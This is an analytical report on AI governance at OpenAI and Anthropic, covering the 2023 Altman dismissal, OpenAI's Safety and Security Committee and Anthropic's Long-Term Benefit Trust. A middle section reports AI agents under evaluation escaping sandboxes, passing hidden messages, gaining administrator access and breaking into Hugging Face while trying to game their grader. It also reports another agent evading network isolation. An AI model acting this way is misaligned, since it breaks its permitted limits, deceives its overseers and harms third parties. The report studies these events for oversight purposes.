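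Mira Murati testified that, when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the legal department had decided a later model did not need to go to the DSB. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that The New Yorker has identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati then asked the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and found that what he and Altman were saying "were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, 2026).

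Murati made sure the model went through the DSB anyway, according to the news site TokenFeed. This complicates the allegation by Musk's lawyer that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. If Murati's account is accurate and The New Yorker identified the right model, Altman misdescribed the legal advice, but the review still took place because Murati checked what she had been told. Like the FDA's advisory committees, the DSB could influence only what others sent to it.

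Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor of xAI, his own AI company (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Its lawyers also got Campbell to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

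The concession weakens Musk's position as a critic of OpenAI, but a company can be more careful than its rival and still let a model go without review. Murati's description of her complaint helps OpenAI more. In a passage quoted by the site AIChief, she called it "completely management related" and said Altman had undermined her ability to do her job. She did not describe the dispute as a case of a dangerous model nearly reaching the public.

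### Five days in November 2023

Sutskever testified that he had had concerns about Altman for about a year before the dismissal. He confided in Toner and wrote the board a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause", and that the directors objected to a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

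On Friday 17 November, at about noon in California, the board dismissed Altman on a video call. He had five to ten minutes' warning, and Microsoft had little more. In its public statement, quoted by Fortune (2023), the board accused him of hindering its work by not being "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave no example. Murati became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as its chair but wanted him to stay at the company. He quit within hours, and three senior researchers also resigned.

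By Saturday, several investors, including Microsoft, were pressing for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to reinstate him and resign, but they had not reached a deal by the deadline.

Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati and other executives wanted a new board, but the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch.

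On Monday Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors did. Sutskever signed it too and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. He later testified that he had backtracked to try to save the company from destruction.

Even Shear, the board's own choice of chief executive, threatened to resign unless the directors provided evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. By Tuesday night the two sides had an agreement, and on Wednesday OpenAI confirmed that Altman would return, as DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported.

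Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-CEO of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. CNBC's *Sam Altman's back. Here's who's on the new OpenAI board* pointed out that the old board had included academics and researchers, while the new directors had extensive backgrounds in business and technology. Campbell testified that she worried about the newcomers' lack of similar safety experience.

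The old directors did get some concessions in return. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation by outside lawyers. In December OpenAI also published a safety plan that allowed the board to reverse executives' decisions, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). The board already had full legal control, so this power was hardly new, but the plan also promised it regular safety reports.

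### What outweighed the board's legal power

The directors still had their legal rights that week. They could have refused to resign and kept Shear as interim CEO. But if the signatories had quit as they threatened, the board would have controlled a company with about 25 employees.

A frontier developer depends on people who know how to train its models, and those people can leave. Normally they would scatter among many employers, so each would have reason to hesitate. Microsoft's new team, led by Altman, gave OpenAI's staff an obvious place to go together, which made their threat to leave far more believable.

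OpenAI also developed its models on Microsoft's Azure computers, and part of the $10 billion Microsoft had committed came as computing credit. Microsoft had a license to OpenAI's technology, so if it had hired Altman's team, it could have continued much of OpenAI's work without the board's permission. The directors had no comparable replacement for the computers or the staff, which gave Microsoft a strong bargaining position even without threatening to cut OpenAI off.

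Employees also expected money from a planned share sale. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of existing shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Some people probably signed the staff letter out of loyalty to Altman or fear for the company's future, and others to protect their shares, but the number of signatures doesn't show how many had each motive. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

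In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed overseer's choice always takes effect. The model therefore doesn't cover what happened at OpenAI, where the directors made a choice but the people and companies they needed to carry it out refused.

### Powerless, clumsy or uninformed

The nonprofit board controlled who held the top job at OpenAI, even though its decision was quickly reversed. Four directors removed one of the best-known executives in technology in a single afternoon without asking any investor, and then appointed two successors. No advisory council could have done the same. But the board had very little control over whether employees would work for the person it chose.

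There is also plenty of evidence that the directors used their power badly. They surprised Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power. They gave employees only a vague accusation against Altman, although Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of internal messages and other documents for them. An internal company memo then ruled out "malfeasance", which left staff to guess what he had done. The directors also lost the support of Murati, who had questioned Altman's management in memos to the board but then pushed for his return.

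Releasing part of this material might have kept some employees on the board's side, but it probably would not have been enough. A pattern of many small episodes is hard to explain in a public statement, and Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The share sale would have been in danger even if the directors had explained themselves well.

The complaint that Altman did not keep the directors informed is supported by the most testimony. McCauley told the court that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner has also accused Altman of giving them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Both lost their seats in the dispute, so they have a reason to defend what they did. But Murati and Sutskever, who both supported Altman's return in 2023, also testified that he had been untruthful,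 so the complaint is hard to dismiss as the losing side's excuse.

The board supervised so little before November 2023 because it was poorly informed. Poor information does less to explain why the board failed to make Altman's removal last, because by then the directors had Sutskever's documents and knew enough to act. Their biggest gap in knowledge that week was about the staff. A better-prepared board might have held out longer or won better terms, but it probably could not have kept Altman out while Microsoft was ready to hire him and nearly all employees were threatening to leave.

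On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so his claims failed under the statute of limitations. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put the claim at $150 billion. The verdict does not help to choose between these explanations, because the finding on timing did not settle whether Altman had misled the directors or whether the DSB had done its job. The testimony is still useful because witnesses gave it under oath, although lawyers with a case to win chose the questions.

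Altman accepted an investigation in 2023. In March 2024 the law firm that conducted it, WilmerHale, concluded that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. That conclusion leaves open whether the directors had good reason to remove him. OpenAI released no written report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached it.

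## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2024

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, two months after Sam Altman regained his seat on the board. Altman planned to lead the committee, which could only make recommendations. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that he had dismantled an earlier safety group weeks before. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher who left at about that time, accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products".

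The new committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices and recommending changes, including more independent oversight. In September 2024 Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat throughout the 2023 crisis; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

The committee gained the authority to delay a release over safety concerns. But OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", without making clear who would have the final say if they disagreed. OpenAI's leaders were to brief the committee on the safety tests for each major release. The committee reviewed the launch criteria and test results for o1, one of the first models it looked at.

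### What the attorneys general secured

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and policy advocates that follows the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained in return. Four of them largely determine what the Safety and Security Committee can do.

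| Term | What OpenAI agreed to | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Mission-only decisions | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests | Which decisions count as safety and security |
| Approval right | The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security | What the unpublished contract covers |
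| Power to halt | The committee may require safeguards, up to halting a model's release | Whether it could also halt training or internal use |
| Separate chair | Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board and may observe the company's board meetings | How independent the committee is when its other members sit on both boards |

The mission-only rule prevents directors from rejecting a delay because it would cost investors money, but they could still reject it because it would let a less careful rival win. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that humanity benefits when OpenAI stays ahead of such rivals.

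The approval right depends on a contract between the nonprofit and the company it controls. If the company ignored the committee, the nonprofit would have to enforce that contract, but in early September 2026 nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit can also remove the company's directors, but its board would mostly be removing its own members. The attorneys general could still intervene, since OpenAI made its promises to them.

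Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But the agreements probably made those powers harder to take away, because OpenAI's board would now have to break a commitment to two state governments to weaken the committee. In 2024, the board could presumably have done so with a simple vote.

### The delays Kolter described

Kolter's May 2026 testimony is still the best evidence of how the committee uses its powers. Besides the two formal requests for delay, he described "many other times" when the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model. He testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee exercised its authority.

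The delays caused by requests for data may matter more than the two formal delays. A committee that delays a model's release until it gets the data is roughly applying a rule that models can't be released without evidence, which gives even a poorly informed overseer some influence.

The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. OpenAI's managers may have respected the committee, or its requests may have been easy to meet. A two-day wait for a missing test result and a three-month wait for a new safeguard would both count as delays, and Not For Private Gain pointed out that the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers.

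### The Hugging Face incident

Kolter's examples all concerned models that OpenAI wanted to release. The committee faced a different problem in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

OpenAI had placed the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, away from one another. But the agents could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents began leaving one another files there, using it as a message board, and got the service to fetch things from the internet.

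| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message | |
| Late May | Reached the internet | One team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | Responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it crashed | Opened a security incident, then rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages |
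| 7–8 July | Created a new message board and regained internet access | Resumed the hacking evaluations |
| 9–13 July | Broke into another company's test system, then into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own computers | Detected unusual activity, connected it to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

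The agents were mostly trying to cheat on their test, which contained 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they had read the test's published paper and believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

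OpenAI's staff had three chances to prevent the break-in: when a team saw the message board in May, when responders decided not to stop the evaluation in June, and when the company resumed testing in July. OpenAI says the warning from May did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage. If so, they did not know the message board existed when they erased it.

Three weeks earlier, Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) had given an account less favorable to OpenAI. It reported that the company discovered the messages in early July and revoked the agents' ability to post them. If so, someone at OpenAI knew about the messages when testing resumed.

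Other warnings are vaguer. The coalition quotes a Time magazine article in which an OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure shortly before the break-in, though he may have left for unrelated reasons.

### What the committee could have known

The agreements make the committee responsible for overseeing the company's "safety and security processes and practices", and one of those practices had an obvious gap. It would still be unfair to blame a part-time committee for the advice that responders gave on 27 June, since no board can supervise every test and staff on call have to make such decisions quickly.

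OpenAI had monitoring software that read its agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company used it on many frontier training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI later concluded that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The committee could have found this gap in advance by asking which evaluations ran without monitoring, but it is not publicly known whether it asked.

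It is also not publicly known when the committee first heard about the escapes. On 24 July an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's investigation had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The security vendor DoControl, summarising OpenAI's response in July, wrote that OpenAI was regularly briefing the committee on its new controls.

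Both descriptions cover events after OpenAI discovered its role in the attack. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier sandbox failures. If the leaders handling the July outage had not heard about the message board, four outside directors probably had not either.

Outside investigators could not settle this because their review did not cover the decisions in May and June. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. California's lawsuit over the attack may reveal more about the earlier decisions.

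### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI's response went much further than delaying a release. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) of its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI described the "significant cost and delays" to its research but did not mention the committee, so the committee may have pushed for the pause or only heard about it.

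OpenAI also made it easier for staff to stop a run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new rules under which monitoring software alerts safety and security teams to worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On 20 September another agent, which was training on search tasks, used a flaw in the network's address system to get out and send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's new safety rules. If the alert was among the most severe, the responders missed the August deadline by a wide margin.

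OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It has also built a central control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Someone still has to give that order, and in June the responders knew about the suspicious activity and advised against stopping.

### Who decides at each stage

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, similar to those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level of AI and make rigorous arguments difficult.

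In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a three-stage process in which a model moves from research to internal use by employees and then to public release. The model must pass a safety review before each move, and OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence is too weak. The table combines these rules with the August alert rule and the 2025 Preparedness Framework.

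| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Stop a research job after a model reaches the internet | Monitoring software stops it automatically and alerts security staff |
| Pause activity after another severe alert | The responders, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| Move a model from research to employees | A safety review; the internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decision |
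| Release a model to the public | A safety review; company leaders accept or reject the advisory group's recommended safeguards, and the board's committee can require more or halt the release |
| Publish an incident when staff disagree | The Safety Advisory Group |

The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI's own leaders. The board's committee oversees every stage, but its only confirmed power to stop a model applies to public release. Moving a model from research to internal use may be riskier, though. Models that employees use can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞. Since the advisory group only "may" check the decision to allow internal use, a model could apparently reach employees without either group having examined it.

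In July 2026, OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a model built to work for long periods. The company warned that such a model can learn what an approval system fails to catch and get around the system, even when each step the model takes looks acceptable.

Astra went through the release process while OpenAI was still rewriting the rules. On 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

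OpenAI held back one version that month but had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. If the approval right works as the attorneys general intended, the committee must have cleared Astra or at least chosen not to block it. The release alone does not show whether the committee obtained any extra safeguards first.

### The coalition's criticisms and OpenAI's replies

In September 2026 the coalition Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI on all 20 concessions. It rated five as compliant and presumed compliance with another eight, often because it had seen no sign of a breach. It did not prove an outright breach, but it judged three "potentially noncompliant", including the mission-only rule and the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

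Its complaint about overlapping boards is partly about money. Six of the ten nonprofit directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Poe, a service run by D'Angelo's company Quora, is a major OpenAI customer. On 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, it appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that buys from OpenAI. A customer has some reason to be careful, because an unsafe model could harm its business, but it may also want the newest model quickly.

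A good argument for some overlap between the nonprofit's and the company's boards is that directors who sit on both hear about the company's plans directly. The independent directors of 2023 complained that Altman told them too little. Kolter's observation rights are supposed to keep him informed without dividing his loyalty, so the nonprofit could probably have more directors who only observe the company's board and still be well informed.

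The committee's lack of known staff is a more serious weakness. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and the ones it has announced work on grants and general operations. In early September it still had no chief executive. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of anyone employed to help the committee oversee the company.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". The coalition treats this as a sign that OpenAI has lost sight of the nonprofit's oversight role. But Taylor was answering a question about safety research staff, so the coalition may be reading too much into his words.

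The company must supply the nonprofit with people and resources free of charge, under another unpublished agreement. The committee could therefore borrow OpenAI's safety engineers. These engineers would understand the models well, but they would be examining their colleagues' work and would later go back to working under the same managers.

Accounts also differ on how well OpenAI organises the experts on whom the committee depends. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a spokesperson who said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in different teams now handle these subjects. It matters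 to the committee whether anyone still combines their findings before a briefing.

The coalition also wants OpenAI to publish the contract that contains the committee's approval right and the board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Without these documents, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee could have stopped the July evaluations, or whether its rights would survive the stock market listing that OpenAI plans for 2027 or sooner. Publishing the relevant clauses would take very little effort and would reveal nothing about how a model works.

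OpenAI has partly conceded the criticism of its Preparedness Framework. The company promised to review the framework at least once a year but last updated it in April 2025, before the restructuring. It had also promised to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but rated Astra as Critical before making that update, according to Not For Private Gain. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI acknowledged in August that the framework, largely written in 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

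The coalition calls OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 a "watered-down version" of the company's earlier Preparedness Framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must work with outside testers and must stop further development of a model at the Critical level until it has adequate safeguards. The newer framework does not include the commitment to stop development, and its only provision on outside testing is that the company "may solicit and obtain input".

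OpenAI (2026) had already explained, when it published the newer document, that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond the law. That is a reasonable reply to the charge that OpenAI dropped its old promises, but it does not address enforcement. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking the framework that the developer adopts to comply with the state's AI law. For OpenAI, that is the newer, weaker framework. The committee may be the main body left to enforce the commitments found only in the Preparedness Framework.

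### Paul Christiano and the October deadlines

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He called these numbers subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model.

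Christiano worries that AI may soon automate AI research. Each improvement could then produce more and better automated researchers, and he thinks this might yield superintelligent systems within six months of full automation. Developers also train their agents to obtain as much reward as possible, which he fears could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He wrote that recent incidents suggest this is no longer just theoretical.

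He does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes the company could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and because he hopes to contribute expertise to the committee. He also said he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment shouldn't count for much until outsiders can see the committee's decisions.

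His expertise should still help, because he can read the technical evidence and is likely to know which missing test to ask for. But he can only interpret what OpenAI shows the committee, and in May and June, warnings did not reach the right people even inside the company.

The appointment may also have met a deadline. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to find a second director who, like Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and in early September it had not named one. In his statement, Christiano mentions only the nonprofit's board. If he has not also joined the company's board, OpenAI met the requirement about seven weeks early.

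OpenAI's first annual report on progress towards its mission was due at about the same time. OpenAI had not published it by early September, and it is unconfirmed whether it did so by the October anniversary. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the committee had delayed or halted a release, what staff and money the committee had, and how the company had told it about the events that led to the Hugging Face attack.

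## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of outsiders who choose most of the company's directors and can replace them. The board can in turn dismiss the chief executive, but the trustees have no vote on whether to train or release a model. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release but cannot replace the company's directors. Paul Christiano, one of the Trust's first five trustees in 2023, later joined the OpenAI committee.

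### How the trustees get their power

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, and only shareholders can remove or sue them. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it argued that this pushes directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves by bargaining over terms, but most of the public has no contract with an AI company and cannot charge it for the risks it creates. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, so its directors could already consider those risks, but it also wanted someone who could replace directors who ignored them.

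The company's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain how the arrangement works:

1. Anthropic created a special class of shares, called Class T. The shares have almost no financial value, but whoever holds them can elect and remove some of the directors.
2. The company gave these shares to a trust under Delaware law. Most trustees look after property for particular people. These trustees serve a purpose instead, the same one as Anthropic's: to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.
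3. Five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic decide how to vote the shares.
4. At first the trustees could elect one of the company's five directors. The number would rise to two and then three, a majority, as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money.

The gradual increase gave Anthropic time to correct mistakes in an untested design. The company also thought that a young business works better with fewer people to consult, and that checks on it matter more as its effects on society grow.

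Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote, though they must consult the directors and the chief executive about candidates. Terms last one year and can be renewed without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Short terms make it easy for the trustees to drop a colleague who is doing badly, but also one who is merely difficult.

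### Seats left empty

The Trust was slow to use its main power, which is to choose a majority of Anthropic's directors. It gained that right in November 2024, according to a schedule quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, but its appointees did not form a majority until April 2026.

| Date | Event | Seats the Trust could fill | Seats its appointees held |
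|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, a software executive, joins the board | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| July 2024 | The Trust gains a second seat | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024 | The Trust gains a third seat | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joins | 4 of 7 | 3 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joins | 4 of 7 | 4 |
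| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 4 of 7 | 3 |

When Anthropic (2026) announced Liddell's appointment, it did not say who chose him. But Anthropic later wrote that Narasimhan's arrival gave Trust-appointed directors a majority, which is true only if the Trust appointed Liddell.

That majority lasted less than seven weeks. The trustees had still not replaced Kreps by 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described the company's charter. With six directors left, the Trust's three appointees could tie with the other three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally break the tie. The empty seat therefore shifted control of a divided board from the Trust's appointees to Amodei. The board may never have split this way, since directors don't have to side with whoever appointed them.

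The Trust has also been short of trustees. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that two founding trustees were leaving and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was joining. That left three trustees for five seats. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Stubbs joined in October, and one seat was still vacant when the company listed its shares the following month.

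Cuéllar went from choosing Anthropic's directors to working for its management in about seven months. Trustees may not own shares in the company, but one who hopes for a job there has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Cuéllar's move is not evidence that he was lenient as a trustee. Still, a waiting period before trustees could work for the company would be an easy way to remove doubts about leniency.

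The trustees' backgrounds have changed too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise. Christiano had made his career in that field, but the four current trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members may be good at judging whether a director is honest and independent, but they may be less able to tell whether that director has misread a safety test.

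### Who decides about models

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make the most important decisions about AI. The trustees advise the directors and managers, but their main influence is supposed to come from appointing directors. A director who depends on the trustees for a seat has less reason to put an early launch ahead of careful testing for catastrophic risks. The trustees had no formal say when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026.

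The company must also warn the trustees before it takes certain major actions. Loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a stronger power to block important decisions, but Morley and colleagues mention only advance notice. With that notice, the trustees could still persuade the directors they appointed to vote against a plan, or replace those directors if there were time.

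The Trust probably comes closest to overseeing individual models through the board's safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee's members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both Trust appointees. If *The Filing*, a blog post by thesythesis.ai, is right, the trustees can also request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. A critical review might embarrass managers into delaying a model's release, but it would not require them to.

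Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's rules for matching safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities. The first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with those abilities. Under the 2024 version, the board had to approve any change to the policy in consultation with the Trust. The trustees could advise on changes, including changes to the pause commitment, but the directors made the final decision.

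In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. The blog post *The Trust* dates the change to 24 February and argues that the old fixed limit gave the company an incentive to misreport how close it was to reaching it. That is a fair criticism of fixed limits, but the old promise also gave outsiders a fairly clear way to tell whether the board would accept a costly delay, which the change removed.

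The Trust had appointed three of the six directors by that date, and Liddell had joined only eleven days earlier. The change is therefore weak evidence about what a board with a Trust-appointed majority would do. The trustees' right to be consulted did not preserve the promise, either because they agreed with the change or because the board could act without their agreement.

### The delay of November 2026

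On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that the company would use the time until January to improve security and alignment (getting models to behave as people intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

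Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The delay shows that Anthropic was willing to slow down on its own, at least briefly, although a month earlier Mowshowitz had concluded from its share-offering documents that it would not.

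The training delay may have only a tiny effect on AI progress. In December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or eight to twelve hours per week of delay. This is presumably in part because Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' training runs continue. The estimate does not measure what Anthropic might gain from six weeks of work on security, which could be the better argument for the delay.

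The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some time for safety, but it is poor evidence of the Trust's influence, because a chief executive can postpone a training run without asking the trustees. The trustees may have encouraged Amodei to do it, or chosen directors who did, but a company without a trust could have made the same announcement.

### Who can overrule the trustees

A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this "failsafe" because people rarely get such an unusual design right on the first try. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power and the stakes grow.

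The LessWrong essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that a body whose powers investors can remove may not be able to resist them. The objection was hard to answer in 2023 because neither Anthropic nor its lawyers had published the percentage of investor support needed to remove those powers. A trust that 60% could override would be much weaker than one that required 95%. Loops found no override provision in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was then unpublished.

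Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 changed who is most likely to overrule the trustees. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's seven co-founders and its employees can now do so together. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, but their shares carry no general vote, so the trustees are probably at less risk from big investors than from the co-founders and employees.

In 2023 OpenAI's employees reversed the dismissal of Sam Altman by threatening to leave. If Anthropic's trustees replaced directors to remove Amodei, his co-founders and staff might reverse the decision by voting. A vote would be more orderly than a mass resignation, and it would protect the company if the trustees made a serious mistake. But the trustees would know in advance that they could not win a dispute with the founders without support from much of the workforce.

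Enforcement is another weak point because a trust without beneficiaries has nobody who would naturally sue if the trustees neglected their duties. Its founding document therefore has to name someone who can. Morley and colleagues write that the company can enforce the Trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough of the stock for long enough. The holding period probably discourages investors from buying shares just to attack the Trust.

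These rules work reasonably well against trustees who are too hard on Anthropic. They work less well against trustees who are too soft, because the company and its shareholders would have little reason to complain and the public would have no right to complain. OpenAI's 2025 agreements are stronger in this respect because two state attorneys general can enforce them.

### What the trustees and the public can find out

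Although the trustees don't work at Anthropic, they can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit.

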